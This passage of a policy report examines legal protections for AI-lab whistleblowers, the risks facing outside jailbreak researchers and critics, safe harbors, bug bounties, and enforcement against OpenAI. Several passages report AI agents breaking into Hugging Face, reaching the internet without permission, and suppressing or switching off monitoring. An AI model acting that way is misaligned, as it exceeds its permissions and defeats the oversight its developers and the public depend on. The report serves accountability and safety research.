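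If 10 in every 100 companies would otherwise have committed fraud, a fall of that size would leave roughly eight or nine. The estimate has to rely on frauds that came to light or on signs of manipulation in company accounts. Since rewards should also expose more of the frauds that do happen, a fall in the number discovered probably understates the deterrent effect. But pension fund holdings are only a rough guide to whether an employee expected a reward.

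Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) asked in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* whether larger rewards attract better cases or just more of them. They studied more than 5,000 lawsuits under the federal law behind qui tam rewards, and compared parts of the country where court rulings had made whistleblowing more lucrative with parts where rulings had made it less so. Where the incentives were stronger, employees filed more suits, and the government investigated them for longer, joined a larger share and settled a larger share. If the extra suits had been mostly opportunistic, those shares should have fallen.

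*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses changes in state unemployment benefits to study whether fear of retaliation deters employees from speaking up. That fear could not be observed directly, but benefits reduce the financial harm of being fired. When a state raised its benefits, employees made more workplace safety complaints to the federal regulator. A state might raise benefits for reasons that also affect safety, but the result suggests that some employees keep quiet because they cannot afford to lose their jobs.

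For AI researchers, a few hundred dollars a week in unemployment benefits would make little difference. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign its non-disparagement agreement (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). A Dodd-Frank award is 10% to 30% of the money the government collects, so the government would have to collect $6.7 million to $20 million for an award to replace that sum. An award would also require that the lab broke securities law, for example by misleading its investors about safety.

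Neither SB 53 nor the main federal proposal on AI whistleblowers offers a reward. Copying Dodd-Frank's formula would not help much with SB 53, because the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, and a 30% share of that is $300,000. An employee whose warning prevents a disaster might also get nothing, because there may be no penalty to share. A fund that paid fixed sums for useful warnings would avoid this problem, but someone would have to judge which warnings were useful.

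### What SB 53 covers

SB 53's own whistleblower protection applies only to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, that the developer has broken SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

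A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and tell directors about the reports every quarter. The rules of proof resemble those in Sarbanes-Oxley, and an employee who sues and wins can recover legal fees.

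In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Earlier drafts would have covered contractors, who are often the people writing test questions or reading transcripts. An engineer who trains models but has no formal responsibility for risk may also be ineligible.

The narrow definition matters less when a lab has broken the law, because an older section of California's labour code protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency or a manager. In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). An OpenAI employee in any department who had good reason to think the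 accusation was right could have told the attorney general and relied on the older section for protection, without having to show that anyone was in danger.

The attorney general's lawsuit may widen this route. It relies on California's unfair competition law and alleges that OpenAI's assurances about its safeguards were misleading. If the courts agree, an employee who reports that a lab has misdescribed its safeguards would be reporting a violation of law, even where no AI statute covers those safeguards.

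But SB 53 doesn't count every serious failure as an incident. Under the law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack caused neither, so the law did not cover it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. An employee who warned of another such break-in might therefore have trouble pointing to a breach of SB 53. The danger clause would help only if the employee could reasonably argue that the next break-in might harm more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage.

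### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. It has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law protects employees, former employees and some contractors who report either a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as the exception among states, which mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking. If an employee thought an AI agent might disable a hospital's computers and kill five patients, the danger would be far below SB 53's threshold, but New York's labour law could cover the report.

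New York's law protects disclosures to a supervisor or a public body. Employees usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent and serious danger.

The European Union's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of its AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects almost anyone who learned of a breach through work, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff. They can report to the company or to the authorities, in either order. If their employer later punishes them, it has to prove that it had another reason.

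The directive also protects some people who go public, which is unusual. They may do so if they have told the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months, or six in complicated cases. They may also go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that the authorities are likely to ignore the report or expose them to retaliation.

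Like most whistleblower laws, the EU's whistleblower directive covers only reports about breaches of law. But it counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, and it covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a lab that has ignored a serious danger is probably already in breach. The directive would protect staff in American labs' European offices more than their colleagues in San Francisco, because it works through the national laws of EU countries, and a California court is unlikely to apply those laws to a dismissal in California.

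### Danger that breaks no law

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did little to protect them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The same problem arose in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher went public with his fear that AI could escape human control, because he was warning about where the technology might lead rather than accusing his employer of an offence. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that lawmakers responded by calling for new rules.

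The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is meant to close this gap. It would protect AI employees who report a violation of law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues, who advocate for AI whistleblowers, call the bill the strongest current proposal.

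In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, now covering contractors too, as an amendment to the defence bill. The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower protections. None of these was law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. They thought the defence bill offered the best chance of a vote, because Congress passes one every year, though many amendments never reach the final text.

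The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal government employees, so courts have already interpreted it. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police, lost her job after telling *The Washington Post* that a shortage of officers was endangering the public. In 2010, a federal appeals court said in her case that whether a danger meets the standard depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how bad it would be. She got her job back the following year.

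Some warnings about AI would fare better on these questions than others. An OpenAI employee who reported in June 2026 that agents were reaching the internet without permission during hacking tests would have had a strong case, since the harm was likely and close. Someone who expects a future model to escape human control can describe an enormous harm, but experts disagree about how likely it is and when it might happen, so a court might call the warning speculation. Even under the Grassley bill, the general fears in the 2024 letter might not qualify for protection, though a report about a particular weakness probably would.

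Employers could object that the standard would let any employee who loses an internal argument take it to the government. Safety researchers disagree constantly, and a lab cannot treat each disagreement as a protected report. Requiring a reasonable belief and a specific danger would exclude some of these disputes, and an agency can receive a report without publishing the lab's secrets. The qui tam evidence also suggests that making whistleblowing more attractive need not lower the quality of cases, but it comes from alleged fraud against the government, where investigators could check past events and payments.

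Proving why somebody lost a job is difficult under any standard. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

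### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was also METR's contact at OpenAI. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

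OpenAI has explained the firings only briefly. It first told the newspaper that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later, it wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI insists the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link it to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

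The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published on October 8. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. The individual cases differ considerably:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. His answer was that "talking to METR was my job".
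- **Balesni** was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he coordinated with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- **Wang** says the reason she got was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she says she asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, but the IT department didn't act. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

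They also denied leaking material to The Information for a September article on the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, which had raised concerns about how well anyone could monitor such models. They argued, plausibly but not conclusively, that they had no motive because the leak had damaged their own work with other companies.

The two sides disagree most clearly about the rules. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the company was still writing the relevant ones during the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Both could be partly right, because OpenAI could have had a clear general policy on confidential documents but no settled policy on what a METR contact may say during an emergency. Korbak could also have been doing his job and still have shared something he should not have. The letter repeatedly appeals to the norms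 at OpenAI, which may have allowed something the written policies prohibited.

Koch and his co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for sharing it. The timing makes the accusation plausible, since the dismissals came less than three weeks after Altman promised employee-like access and two days after the White House accord. But OpenAI denies that the researchers' safety concerns were the reason, and Wang's account of her own dismissal is about an email inbox, so the three may not all have lost their jobs for the same reason.

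Outsiders still don't know which policies OpenAI had in mind, when it adopted them, what information the three allegedly mishandled, or who received it. They also don't know whether OpenAI has treated similar conduct by other employees the same way. A dated copy of the policy would settle part of the dispute, and METR would know what Korbak sent it. The email system's records could show how many of the executive's messages Wang opened. The researchers also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

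They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. They also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Outsiders can't easily check this, but the dismissals could have had that effect even if OpenAI didn't intend it. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can only guess how much contact with an evaluator is safe.

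### Which disclosures would the law have covered?

The table shows whom an insider can tell under each law. The last row describes a bill, and the others describe laws in force.

| Law | What an insider can report | Evaluator | Journalist | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Fraud or a breach of SEC rules at a listed company | Doubtful | No | Federal agencies |
| Dodd-Frank | A breach of securities law | No | No | The SEC |
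| SB 53 | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | No | No | California's attorney general and federal authorities |
| California's general law | Any breach of law | No | No | Any government agency |
| New York's general law | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger | No | No | Public bodies |
| EU directive | A breach of the AI Act | Only if the company appoints it to receive reports | In some cases | National and EU authorities |
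| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger | No | No | Federal agencies and Congress |

Regulators are by far the safest outsiders for an insider to tell. An OpenAI employee in California who gave the attorney general a list of undisclosed incidents could probably rely on the state's general whistleblower law, since the attorney general argues that OpenAI's conduct was illegal. Federal law also gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation. This immunity does not cover someone who reports a danger without suspecting a violation, so a lab could still threaten that person with a lawsuit.

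Sarbanes-Oxley would not have protected the researchers OpenAI dismissed, because the company had no listed shares at the time. The law covers employees at Google, Meta and, now that its shares are listed, Anthropic, but only when they report fraud or violations of SEC rules. An Anthropic employee may be able to use it if they think a risk report misled shareholders, but not if they think the report was honest and the model too dangerous.

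An insider who talks to a journalist has little protection in the United States beyond anonymity. American labour law protects most employees below the rank of supervisor when they speak to the press together about their own pay and working conditions, but it usually doesn't cover warnings about danger to the public. The OpenAI insiders who spoke to Reuters about the German wiki therefore took a real risk. In Europe, they might have had protection if they had gone to the authorities first and waited, or if the danger had been urgent. The Grassley bill copies the standard of danger that applies to federal employees, but not their freedom to tell a newspaper about such a danger, as Chambers did.

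Evaluators are the biggest omission from these protections. Korbak says OpenAI fired him over contact with METR, which is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI's management. None of the American laws in the table would clearly have protected that contact, even if he had told METR about a catastrophic danger. He would have had a stronger claim if he had reported the same danger to a manager or the attorney general, because his work on risk probably made him a covered employee under SB 53. He could then have argued that the report contributed to his dismissal. In their letter, the three researchers do not claim to have lost their jobs over such a report.

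An embedded evaluator might count under Sarbanes-Oxley as someone "working for the employer" with authority to investigate, but that argument is too uncertain for an insider to risk their career on. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list of people who can receive protected reports. A lab could also make evaluators recipients by contract, as the EU directive already allows when a company hires an outside body to run its reporting channel. Korbak and colleagues more modestly asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company's November agreements partly do this by listing the employees whom assessors can talk to freely.

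## What legal risks do outside researchers and critics run?

Whistleblower laws don't help a critic who never worked for the lab, and the lab can close her account or sue her. Suppose a doctoral student with an ordinary chatbot subscription finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It works on questions about biological weapons, which the model is supposed to refuse. She never asked the company for permission to test the model, and she wants to publish what she found.

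### What the company could do to her

A company that objects to outside research is most likely to respond by banning the researcher. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven developers and found that the leading companies' terms of service prohibit jailbreaking for any purpose. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, but it withholds most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so readers cannot judge whether the companies had good reasons.

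The exception is Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, found that the generator reproduced copyrighted material, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. The company blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts, and suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars. In September 2024, OpenAI emailed some users to threaten them with a ban after they had tried to make its o1 model reveal its private reasoning.

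A ban could also end the student's other projects if they rely on the same model. Longpre and colleagues say fear of a ban leads some researchers to study milder problems, or to share their findings only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal conversations with people who do such research despite the risk, so it leaves out anyone who decided against it.

The company could sue the student for breaking its terms, but it would struggle to show that a paying customer's questions caused it much loss. A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law, would be more frightening because many violations are also crimes. The 1986 act lets a computer's owner sue anyone who enters without authorization or exceeds their authorized access. Longpre and colleagues worry that a lab could use it against people who query a model in ways the lab did not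 intend.

The Supreme Court made that harder in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a licence-plate database for money. The Court held that he had not violated the act, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. By the same reasoning, a subscriber who asks a forbidden question is probably not hacking. The student would be at greater legal risk if the company banned her and she came back under another name. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that a company had broken the act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

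No frontier lab is known to have sued a safety researcher under the CFAA. OpenAI came closest in February 2024, when it asked a court to dismiss parts of *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit and accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT to get evidence. OpenAI did not bring a hacking claim, but a researcher could reasonably conclude that a lab might call unwelcome testing a crime.

Copyright law is a more remote threat. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A lab might argue that its safety filters are such measures, although a jailbreak gets the researcher an answer, not a copy of the model. In 2024 researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported the request (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024,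 *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*). The office recommended against it that October, largely because it thought the researchers' problems came from companies' control over accounts rather than from Section 1201. The recommendation leaves researchers without a formal exemption, but its reasoning makes a lawsuit under Section 1201 look unlikely to succeed.

Trade secret law penalises people who obtain secrets by improper means. The federal law does not treat reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it functions, as improper, but a company's terms of service may still forbid it. The student runs a greater risk if an employee gives her internal documents, or if she has signed a confidentiality agreement, which some of the labs' testing programmes require of researchers.

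### How security researchers got protection

Researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software used to face similar threats. Many software companies now publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out what outsiders may test, how to report a flaw and how long to wait before publishing it, usually 90 days. Some add a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against anyone who follows the policy. Companies with a bug bounty program also pay for useful reports.

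In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Research qualifies only if the researcher is testing for or fixing a security flaw, avoids harming anyone, and uses the results mainly to make people safer. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent companies from suing. It may not cover much AI research either. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, said it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The student's jailbreak might qualify as a security flaw, but evidence that a model gives women worse medical advice than men probably would not.

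### The call for an AI safe harbor

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two promises, one of them a legal safe harbor. It would protect good-faith researchers from claims under the CFAA, the DMCA and the company's own terms. It would cover research into any behaviour the company's usage policy prohibits, and the company would not have the final say on what counts as good faith.

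The second, a technical safe harbor, would protect researchers' accounts. A university or another trusted body could vet researchers in advance and give them access, or the company could offer a transparent appeal to anyone it had banned. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

A company's promise not to sue researchers does not protect them from prosecution by the state. This matters most for sexual images of children, because possessing them can be a crime even for a researcher who wants to show that an image model produces them. Only a government can make an exception. In November 2025 the British government proposed one that would let approved testers check whether models can produce such images.

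### What the labs offer now

OpenAI widened its safe harbor after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal. In a 2024 version of its bug bounty rules, OpenAI promised to protect research on its models' behaviour as well as on its computer systems, though it would not pay for jailbreaks. Researchers had to keep their findings confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

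In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate bounty for safety problems, which still excludes jailbreaks. It pays, for example, people who find text that an attacker can plant to take control of a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also pays people who get a model to reveal proprietary information about its reasoning, which is close to what the o1 users received warnings for.

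Anthropic's promise is narrower. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, offers a safe harbor for security research but excludes adversarial testing of the company's models. The public bounty rules that Anthropic posted in May 2026 also exclude jailbreaks. The company invites people to email jailbreaks to it, but the student could not safely assume that the safe harbor would cover her. The safe harbor applies only to people who, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if people follow the rules, but one rule is to disclose nothing until the company confirms in writing that they may, and there is no deadline for that confirmation.

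Google's AI bounty pays up to $20,000 but excludes jailbreaks and alignment problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google still encourages people to report them. Meta's safe harbor covered only traditional security research when Longpre and colleagues reviewed it in 2024, and Meta reserved the right to decide who qualified. But researchers can download Meta's Llama models and test them on their own computers without putting an account at risk.

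Two labs pay for jailbreaks through private programmes that researchers must apply to join. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that works across a set of harmful questions about biology. OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a similar find from $25,000 to $50,000 in July. Participants in both programmes must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic bars them from revealing a jailbreak without its consent, even one it has already fixed.

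Keeping a biological jailbreak secret is sensible while it still works. But once the company has fixed the flaw, the agreement mainly prevents the public from learning how long the flaw existed and how quickly the company dealt with it. These programmes therefore help labs find flaws much more than they help outsiders hold labs to account.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbor for AI research that companies can adopt. It covers attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and participating companies agree to support researchers sued by third parties. HackerOne advises that a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and that the two sides should look to established best practice if they disagree. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI one. In the record of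 Anthropic's May 2026 policy, the entry for the AI safe harbor is blank, so Anthropic may not have adopted it.

Klyman and colleagues proposed that Congress add AI to a bill that would protect research on social media, partly because several companies had told them they would not change their policies until the government required it. No American law of this kind seems to have followed. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

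### Would a safe harbor shelter misuse?

One objection is that people who want to misuse a model could call themselves researchers. Klyman and colleagues go too far in replying that safety testing creates no additional risk because hostile governments will find the flaws anyway. A hostile government may be able to find a jailbreak that a lone attacker could not, and publishing it would then help the attacker.

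The conditions that Longpre and colleagues attach are a better answer. Researchers could test only the permitted systems, and would have to avoid harming users or taking their data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period. If a dispute went to court, they would have to justify their actions. Someone who used the student's jailbreak to plan an attack would break these rules and get no protection. To qualify, an attacker would have to report the method to the company, which could then block it. The legal safe harbor would therefore give criminals very little, and few of them worry about breach-of-contract suits anyway.

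The objection is stronger against the technical safe harbor. A lab that sees an account asking detailed questions about pathogens has to decide quickly whether to block it, and an attacker might delay the block by falsely claiming to be a researcher. Allowing appeals after a ban avoids most of this danger, because the company can block the account first and restore it later. Vetting researchers in advance would also help, especially since the university would be responsible for any misuse traced to the access it had granted. But vetting would favour people with the right affiliations. The volunteers who traced OpenAI's agents across public websites might not have qualified, and Longpre and colleagues concede that companies could leave their harshest critics off the list of trusted partners.

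The waiting period is a harder problem. Ninety days is usually long enough to repair ordinary software, but according to OpenAI's bounty rules, model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The student could wait three months and find that her jailbreak still worked. She could then report that it existed and how often it succeeded, without publishing the wording. A safe harbor could require researchers to withhold the wording for the most dangerous flaws, as long as the company could not also forbid them to say that a flaw was still there.

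### One report for many companies

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so the student may have to warn several companies. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that some researchers tell only one developer, some tell nobody, and others post the flaw on social media. They summarise a three-part proposal by 34 authors from AI, law and security.

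First, researchers would fill in a standard report that names the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and identifies the policy that the behaviour violates. Because models do not always give the same answer, the report should also estimate how often the problem occurs. Second, developers would offer a safe harbor, accept anonymous reports, and pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws. Third, a new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to every company affected and decide how long to wait before making it public. A company could ask for more time, but it would no longer control the timing by itself.

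In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 places to report AI flaws and found that only three accept anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53. The team then built a single form with six required questions, which can send one report to many developers, security agencies and incident databases. It keeps no copy, because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop it, and several of the organisations involved have agreed to receive its reports.

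The team has not yet shown that the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. The form also gives researchers no legal protection, and the team lists researchers' liability among the questions that remain difficult. Even if the student reports anonymously, the company may soon identify her by searching its records for the account that used the wording she describes.

### Critics who only write

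Most critics of AI labs read documents, talk to people and publish their opinions without ever jailbreaking a model, so their main legal risk is a defamation suit. American law makes such suits hard for famous companies to win. A lab as prominent as OpenAI would very probably have to prove that a statement was false and that the critic knew it was false or seriously doubted it was true. An honest misreading of a system card would not normally meet that standard. No frontier lab is known to have sued a critic for defamation over a safety claim.

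A company can harm a critic even with a suit it expects to lose, because the critic still has to pay lawyers. Lawyers call such a suit a strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP. California lets a defendant ask the judge to throw out the claim early. The company must show that its claim has some merit before it can demand most kinds of evidence. If the judge throws the claim out, the company pays the critic's legal fees. Many other states have similar laws, but Congress has not passed one. An EU directive that member countries had to put into effect by May 2026 covers cross-border cases.

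Companies can also sue critics without claiming that the criticism is false. In 2023 the social network X, owned by Elon Musk, who also founded the AI lab xAI, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its reports on hate speech. X accused the nonprofit of breaking its terms of service by collecting posts automatically, and of violating the CFAA. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, partly under California's anti-SLAPP law, and wrote that the suit was about punishing the group for its speech. X appealed. An AI watchdog might publish similar research, and these two claims rest on laws that worry AI researchers.

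Anti-SLAPP laws help people whom a company sues, but they generally don't help people who are subpoenaed in someone else's lawsuit. Several nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received such subpoenas in 2025, while OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Musk over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August OpenAI served two subpoenas on Nathan Calvin, one addressed to him personally and the other to his employer, the advocacy group Encode.

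Calvin waited until October, after California's governor had signed SB 53, to go public because he did not want to distract from the bill. Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces his account in *OpenAI #15*. A sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to the door as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner. It demanded all his private communications about SB 53, which Encode had worked on. Calvin believed that OpenAI was using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

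Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this. According to The Decoder, he said that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the dispute, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether the group had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said that delivery by a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only submitted comments on how to fit it with other rules.

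Kwon's explanation accounts for part of OpenAI's request. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, so whether he funded the group was relevant. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed everything Calvin had written privately about a state safety bill for a lawsuit about its corporate structure, unless it suspected that Musk was paying for that campaign too.

OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, the watchdog group that later accused it of breaking SB 53. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said it had never taken money from Musk or spoken to him, and would have told OpenAI so if asked. He also said insurers had refused to cover the group because of news about the subpoena. Without insurance, a small nonprofit may have to avoid even a defamation suit it would win, because it could run out of money before the verdict.

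## What turns a published criticism into a consequence?

A published finding changes little unless somebody with money or authority acts on it. When a company has misstated its accounts, investors punish it far more than courts do. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, followed all 585 companies that American federal authorities pursued for misstated accounts between 1978 and 2002. Only 231 paid any fine or settlement, and the average across all 585 was $23.5 million. But when the misconduct became public, the companies lost an average of 38% of their market value.

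### How markets punish fraud and pollution

Part of that 38% is a price correction rather than a penalty. If a company has reported profits it never made, its shares were overpriced and would fall once investors found out. The researchers attributed 24.5% of the loss to this correction and 8.8% to the fines and settlements that investors expected. They attributed the remaining 66.6% to lost reputation, meaning future income the company would lose because customers, suppliers and lenders would deal with it on worse terms. A company worth $1 billion would lose about $380 million, of which $93 million is the correction, $33 million expected legal penalties and $253 million lost reputation.

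The reputation loss is whatever remains after subtracting the other two, so it includes the effect of anything else investors learned at the same time, such as that the managers were incompetent. The sample also contains only companies that the authorities caught and chose to pursue. Still, the reputation loss is more than 7.5 times the legal penalty, so only a very large error could make the legal penalty the larger of the two.

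*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found, by contrast, that when companies broke environmental laws, their share prices fell only by about as much as the legal penalties would cost them. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the average fall was 0.62% of the company's value, and the part that might reflect lost reputation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Companies with bigger fines lost more, but the type of harm and the cost of cleaning it up made no difference. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis on the original data and on newer cases and again found no significant loss of reputation.

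The usual explanation is that the two offences have different victims. A lender deceived by false accounts can charge more next time, and a customer can buy elsewhere. People who live downstream of a factory usually buy nothing from it, so they have no business to withdraw.

Failures at AI labs can be of either kind. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the immediate victim was an outsider, but any business that lets OpenAI's agents into its own systems had reason to worry about the product. Customers learn much less about their own exposure if a lab skips a test for biological weapons, because the model would work just as well for them and an attack would mostly harm strangers. If the pattern from pollution holds, investors would probably mark that lab down by roughly what they expected it to pay in fines and damages, so a weak legal penalty would also mean a weak market penalty.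 Nobody has measured this for AI labs, and most of them have had no share price to measure it with.

### California's law and California's lawsuit

SB 53 prohibits developers from breaking their published frameworks, and Kodama and Chen also list false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk among the possible violations. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. For a critic who finds a false sentence in a system card, this is the most direct legal route. But the penalty is capped at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just over the law's $500 million threshold and a smaller share for larger developers.

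California's attorney general does not seem to have sought penalties under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. That may matter less than it appears, because the law's designers wanted it mainly to produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an approach in which companies are trusted to design their own safety practices but must disclose the evidence, which officials can check. The report concludes that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and better information on serious incidents. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their own internal use of AI, normally every three months, but the public, including outside critics, does not see it.

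On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under laws older and broader than SB 53. Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived the public about its safeguards and is a public nuisance, the legal term for something that endangers the community at large (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also seeks civil penalties, which can reach $2,500 per violation under California's unfair competition law. At that rate, 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation, and a court might count each misleading message, or each person who received it, as a separate violation.

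This is the clearest case so far of outside detection leading to enforcement against a frontier lab. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The lawsuit came four months after the announcement. Its allegations are unproven, and OpenAI is contesting them. OpenAI told Boone that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab has identified.

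Some of the evidence Bonta cites came from OpenAI, which disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Lawyers at other labs may conclude that it is safer to publish less. A legal duty to report reduces this problem by making silence risky too. SB 53 requires a report when a model deceptively undermines its developer's controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. But those reports are confidential, so the duty keeps information flowing to the state but not to outside critics.

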